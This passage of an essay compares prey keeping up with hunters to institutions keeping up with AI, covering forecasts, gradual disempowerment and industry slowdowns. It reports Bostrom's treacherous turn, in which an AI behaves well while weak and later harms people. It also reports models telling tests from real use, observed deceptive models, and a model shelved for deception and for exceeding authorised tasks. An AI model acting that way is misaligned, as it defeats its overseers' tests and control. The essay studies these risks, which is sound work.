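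Great tits time their egg-laying to match the supply of caterpillars. One study predicted that the birds could cope with warming of nearly 0.5°C per year, but only 0.028°C per year without this plasticity. Pagel and colleagues doubt such high predictions because the model assumes that animals respond equally well in extreme conditions, which they may never have met before.

The extended model also treats plasticity as a fixed rule, such as laying eggs a day earlier for each degree of warming. Learning to avoid a hunter is different because the animal first has to survive a bad encounter or copy another animal that has. The formula therefore can't be used to predict how fast a threat can grow before animals that learn fail to keep up. The best evidence about those animals comes from experiments and field studies.

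### When the hunter adapts too

In these models, the population does not affect how fast the target moves. That assumption may suit a warming climate, but hunters can respond when their prey become harder to catch.

Prey with better defences may be no safer if their predators have improved as well. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen compared this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. He was trying to explain an apparent pattern in the fossil record, in which long-established groups were as likely to die out as young ones. Other researchers have questioned the evidence for this pattern.

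One reason to expect prey to stay ahead is that the side under stronger selection may evolve faster, as Dawkins and Krebs argued in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). Their example, quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *life-dinner principle* and adapted from Aesop, is a fox chasing a rabbit. A rabbit that loses the race dies, while a fox that loses misses a meal but can still have cubs, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits.

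However, if foxes are rare, most rabbits never meet one, and a defence against foxes may not be worth its drawbacks, while foxes have to catch prey all the time. This is the rare-enemy principle. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested the life-dinner principle with mathematical models and found that it doesn't always predict the outcome. Dawkins and Krebs themselves noted that an arms race can end when one side drives the other to extinction.

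The life-dinner principle concerns the speed of evolution on each side, so it gives little reason to expect prey to keep up with human hunters, who can improve by inventing new weapons. It is also unclear how often wary prey caused hunters to improve. Whalers, for example, may have adopted steam ships and explosive harpoons for other reasons. None of the cases in the first table is good evidence of strict coevolution between people and prey.

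### The conditions for keeping up

Together, the animal cases and the models suggest that prey are most likely to keep up under six conditions.

1. Losses stay below what the population can replace until its defences improve. This follows from simple arithmetic, and researchers saw what happens otherwise when cats multiplied among the bettongs. For the extinct American mammals, it is an inference from fossils, dates and simulations.

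2. Early encounters teach more animals than they kill. The evidence comes from experiments with toad baits and small toads, and from observations of moose and whales.

3. The danger gives a warning that prey can connect with harm, and the warning stays the same as the danger grows. Experiments support this too, since predators that got sick from a small dose of toad later avoided larger toads. Fossils can't show what an extinct animal recognised.

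4. Animals that have met the danger can pass on what they learned. Experiments with recorded voices support this for elephants, though indirectly. For sperm whales, it is an inference from logbooks.

5. Defences improve at least as fast as the threat in calendar time. Experiments on rescue and the bettongs' collapse support this, but the exact limits come from models. Its role in prehistoric extinctions is an inference from the heavy losses among large, slow-breeding animals.

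6. The threat doesn't change in kind, or someone limits it when it does. Historical records support this for elephants, rhinos and whales, and direct observation supports it for the bettongs that met a fox. For Madagascar and for South America's new spear points, it is an inference from bones, tools and dates.

Long exposure can help by giving prey time to meet some of these conditions, but it is not one of them. No one can test whether warier mammoths would have survived the arrival of humans in America, so the conditions best supported by experiment come from studies of smaller animals over years instead of millennia.

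## Whether those conditions hold for institutions facing AI

Defences have to improve at least as fast as the threat, and researchers disagree about whether institutions facing AI will have decades or only a few years to improve theirs.

### Does slow adoption leave decades?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform society. They say a better model can appear suddenly but changes society only after companies have built products from it and people have changed how they work. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and reorganised their workers.

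Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Their example is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help find patients whose doctors haven't noticed a problem.

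The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for sepsis, but in a study the group cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Most of this use happened without any decision by hospitals.

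Both accounts can be true, and the combination is bad for hospitals. If doctors start using chatbots within a year but their hospital takes five years to write rules for using them, the hospital will depend on AI for four years without being prepared for it. Criminals also adopt AI without waiting for official approval.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project worries most about the companies that build AI, which face little regulation and can start using a new model as soon as it works. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, by doing more and more of the research that produces the next model. Each model could then take less time to develop than the one before.

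Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. New generations would arrive after about 12, 21, 28, 33, 37, 39 and 42 months. At a constant 12 months each, those seven generations would take seven years. If a legislature needs 21 months to pass a law, two new generations would arrive while it worked on its first law and five while it worked on its second.

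These numbers are invented, and a shortage of chips or slow experiments could end the speed-up early. In the moving-target model, AI progress that sped up like this would be an accelerating target, so a population could keep up for years before the target passed the critical rate.

OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki similarly believe that within the next few years, AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress, and that AI may do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

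In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the speed of research mattered little because AI's benefits and harms come mostly from its use. They have since moved some way towards the opposing view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of self-improvement seriously. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects.

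They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is some evidence that self-improvement is not close. However, AI doesn't have to write good papers to speed up research. Much of the work at an AI company is making code run faster or raising test scores, and success at either is easy to check.

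### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. The table gives some of his examples. FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics problems, and superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting world events.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
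|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours long | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | Solution announced in September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
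| Work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment by now (most forecasters) | None | None |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Overall, events moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

The forecasts of what AI could do were much less accurate than the forecasts about the economy. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI can improve a great deal before society changes much. But revenue from the new systems also grew faster than expected, so people were not ignoring them.

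Todd covers a limited set of forecasts, many of them his own, and progress could slow again. Still, a regulator who had planned around the typical forecast would have started too late, so institutions can't count on forecasters to tell them when to start preparing.

### Failures that teach

Institutions have mostly met the condition that early losses stay small enough to replace. AI has had no large effect on employment, and most organisations recover from break-ins. As with the 2024 elections, this may be because the pressure has been light.

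Institutions have also learned from some early failures. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief collapse in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. The self-driving car company Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence, which was a big part of why it fell behind.

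Social media has been harder to learn from than cars. A car crash happens at a known time and place and involves a car with a known manufacturer, so investigators can usually work out what went wrong. But researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Institutions are therefore likely to cope much better with some AI dangers than with others, even if all of them grow at the same speed.

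Institutions can share lessons more widely than any animal can, for example by publishing lists of exploited software flaws. But Narayanan and Kapoor observe that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and that privacy rules and commercial secrecy restrict what it can share. They argue that these obstacles will slow the spread of AI. The same obstacles will also slow the spread of lessons about its dangers.

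### A danger that behaves well while it is weak

This assumes that a dangerous AI system causes small problems before it causes large ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, excerpted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how people could instead draw the wrong lesson from early experience.

In Bostrom's story, a driverless truck crashes and a military drone kills civilians. Engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in a closed environment. Its behaviour improves as they make it smarter, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating and pursues its own goals at humanity's expense, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

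The AI doesn't have to plan this from the start. Suppose its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, the only way to do that is to be helpful and make money. Later it works out that it could implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal hasn't changed, but good behaviour is no longer the best way to achieve it.

Small cane toads can teach a lizard to avoid large ones, but the AI Bostrom describes would be more like a toad that is nourishing until it is fully grown and then poisonous. The more of these toads a lizard had eaten while they were small, the more readily it would attack a large one.

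Developers test their models before release to catch bad behaviour, but the results are only useful if the models behave the same way in tests as in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models can tell tests from real use much better than chance, and that the newest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do so best. The study did not measure whether the models behave differently in tests.

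Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception. Ordinary safeguards, such as financial controls, would also limit what a deceptive system could do.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such safeguards are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that they would work against a hostile superintelligence. Ordinary computer security assumes that defensive tools such as spam filters aren't working against their users, that criminals will put limited effort into an attack, and that the police and courts will still exist after it. A hostile superintelligence could make all of these assumptions false.

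Developers have already observed leading models behaving deceptively, so a treacherous turn would be less of a surprise than in Bostrom's story. But if developers retrain or discard every model they catch, the remaining models will be either honest or good at hiding their dishonesty. This filtering would act on the threat instead of the prey, and it could make the surviving models look safer than they are.

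### Does AI help let people keep up?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, think that even slow progress would very likely end in catastrophe. They explain why in *What if AI is developed only slowly*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't claim to know how long AI will take to become dangerous. Their argument is about where progress leads:

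1. AI keeps improving, whether quickly or slowly.
2. People cannot keep improving themselves to match it.
3. So more and more power goes to AI, until some collection of AI systems could take the planet's resources.
4. After that, the future goes well for people only if something in that collection deeply cares about them.

In the moving-target model, a population can follow a slow enough target indefinitely because nothing limits how far the population can change. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can change only so far. If they are right, slower progress would give people more time but would not change the outcome.

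However, people can use AI to help them match AI, whereas mammoths could not recruit hunters to protect them. A bank can use AI to spot AI-written fraud, and software companies have used it to find flaws before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject the idea that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI.

They acknowledge that chess is a problem for this view, because a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they think few important tasks are like chess. For example, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

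The AI Futures Project sees no reason for ability to stop improving near the human level. Trained amateurs eventually beat the professional pundits who might have looked like the best possible forecasters in 1980, and teams with better statistical tools did better still. If AI improves in the same way, more tasks will become like chess, where AI is far better than people, and people will have to trust AI helpers whose work they can't check.

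Those helpers might have the same faults as the systems they guard against, especially if the same company trained both. AI help therefore weakens the second step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument but makes the argument depend more on the fourth. If someone can build powerful AI that reliably protects people, people won't need to keep up by themselves, just as the southern white rhino didn't have to cope with rifles by itself.

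### Losing influence without an attack

Institutions that rely on AI for protection could lose control in another way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and governments even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

People control institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a ruler who needs soldiers must worry that they might refuse orders. If AI did the work and the fighting, a government would have less reason to care what people wanted.

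Losses of human influence in one area can lead to losses in another. A company that earns more from AI has more money to influence politics, and politicians who depend less on ordinary people have less reason to restrain the company. People might still vote, but their votes would have less effect.

Institutions could come to rely on AI judgement without any single step looking dangerous. An office that lets AI draft its decisions gets more done, and one that refuses may fall behind. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. If the people in those teams defer to the AI and the teams still win, important work could drift away from human values even though people are still officially doing it.

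A moose that loses a calf to wolves knows that something terrible has happened, but an office that slowly hands over its decisions to AI may notice only that it has become more efficient. Adopting AI can also help the office keep up while causing it to lose control, so adapting faster would not necessarily help.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this scenario leaves out opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process, even though people notice changes, argue about what they mean and organise against them. Jedlička expects the mere prospect of very powerful AI to provoke major social conflict, perhaps before the AI arrives.

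This is a good objection, and such opposition already exists. For example, New York restricted AI in its schools after parents and teachers campaigned against it. But people can only oppose what they notice, and nobody campaigned over the small loss of mathematics practice that researchers later found in an online platform's data.

Opposition also needs a way to apply pressure. A strike does little to an employer who has already replaced the workers. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing for the next few years, while institutions still depend on people. If people wait until AI has taken over most of the work, they may have lost that leverage.

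### Preparing for dangers that have not happened yet

Institutions' biggest advantage over prey is probably that people can discuss a danger years before it exists, as mathematicians did with short encryption keys. Prey could not prepare for human hunters before the hunters arrived.

Foresight helps institutions only if they act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk, because the true risk might be zero. They recommend preparing for unexpected developments in general. The AI Futures Project compares this attitude to that of some people in early March 2020, who played down Covid-19 because nobody had yet proved that it would spread as fast in other countries as it had in Wuhan. By the time there was proof, the best time to prepare had passed.

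Defences against different dangers can also conflict, as they do for Scandinavian moose, which face both wolves and hunters. To contain a superintelligence, governments might allow only a few closely watched companies to build powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that this would concentrate power and make society less resilient. They would rather make AI widely available, but that would make a dangerous system harder to contain.

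### Slowing AI down on purpose

People can also hold back an AI system, whereas prey could not control how fast hunters improved. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

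This is encouraging because the tests found a problem and the company accepted a delay. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also applied only to OpenAI, whose competitors could carry on.

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, so it would help if all the leading developers slowed down together. According to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), three of their leaders (Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk) now back calls to slow down, perhaps for self-serving reasons.

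But acting together may be illegal. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

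Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work didn't have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators about what the law allows.

A government could avoid the problem by requiring every developer to slow down, but such a law would take time to pass and would bind only developers within its jurisdiction. So people can slow AI in a way that prey could never slow hunters, but they have not yet shown that they can do it for long or across the whole industry.

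### Faster than any hunter, with one humanity at stake

Other differences make adapting harder for institutions than it was for prey. Human hunters improved more slowly than AI has. In South America, people hunted for about 2,500 years before they started using Fishtail points, while OpenAI went from shelving one model to releasing another in about two months. A company can also give an improved model to all its users at once, whereas every young hunter had to learn to use a new weapon.

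Fast revision can also make AI safer, because a developer can correct a fault in weeks. Whether it helps on balance depends on how much work goes into safety and how much into making AI more capable.

Some species also had the advantage of living in more than one place. Conservationists could return burrowing bettongs to the Australian mainland only because some had survived on islands. If an AI disaster affected the whole world, there would be no unaffected group of people to learn from it or start again.

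Most failures would be smaller than that. Companies can learn from one another's mistakes, and so can countries. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of nuclear power, where accidents did mostly local harm but the technology provoked a strong backlash in many countries. They note that the backlash severely limited nuclear power's potential, so institutions can also overreact to a danger.

### What counts as success

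The southern white rhino would have counted as a survivor in the extinction studies even when fewer than 100 remained. Hardly anyone who hopes that society will adapt to AI means this kind of survival.

People could also do badly without their numbers falling. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, with no realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between losing power relative to AI and losing it in absolute terms. People could become richer while AI systems made more and more of the decisions.

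A better test of success is whether people can still challenge important decisions, change the aims of the AI systems involved and undo what has gone wrong. A parliament that kept meeting to approve budgets it could not understand would have survived, but it would fail this test.

An institution can pass the test and still change a great deal. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and insist that technology fit around them. They would rather find ways to test new drugs faster than accept slow clinical trials as a permanent limit on what AI can do for medicine. Slow trials give regulators time to adapt, but they also delay treatments that work.
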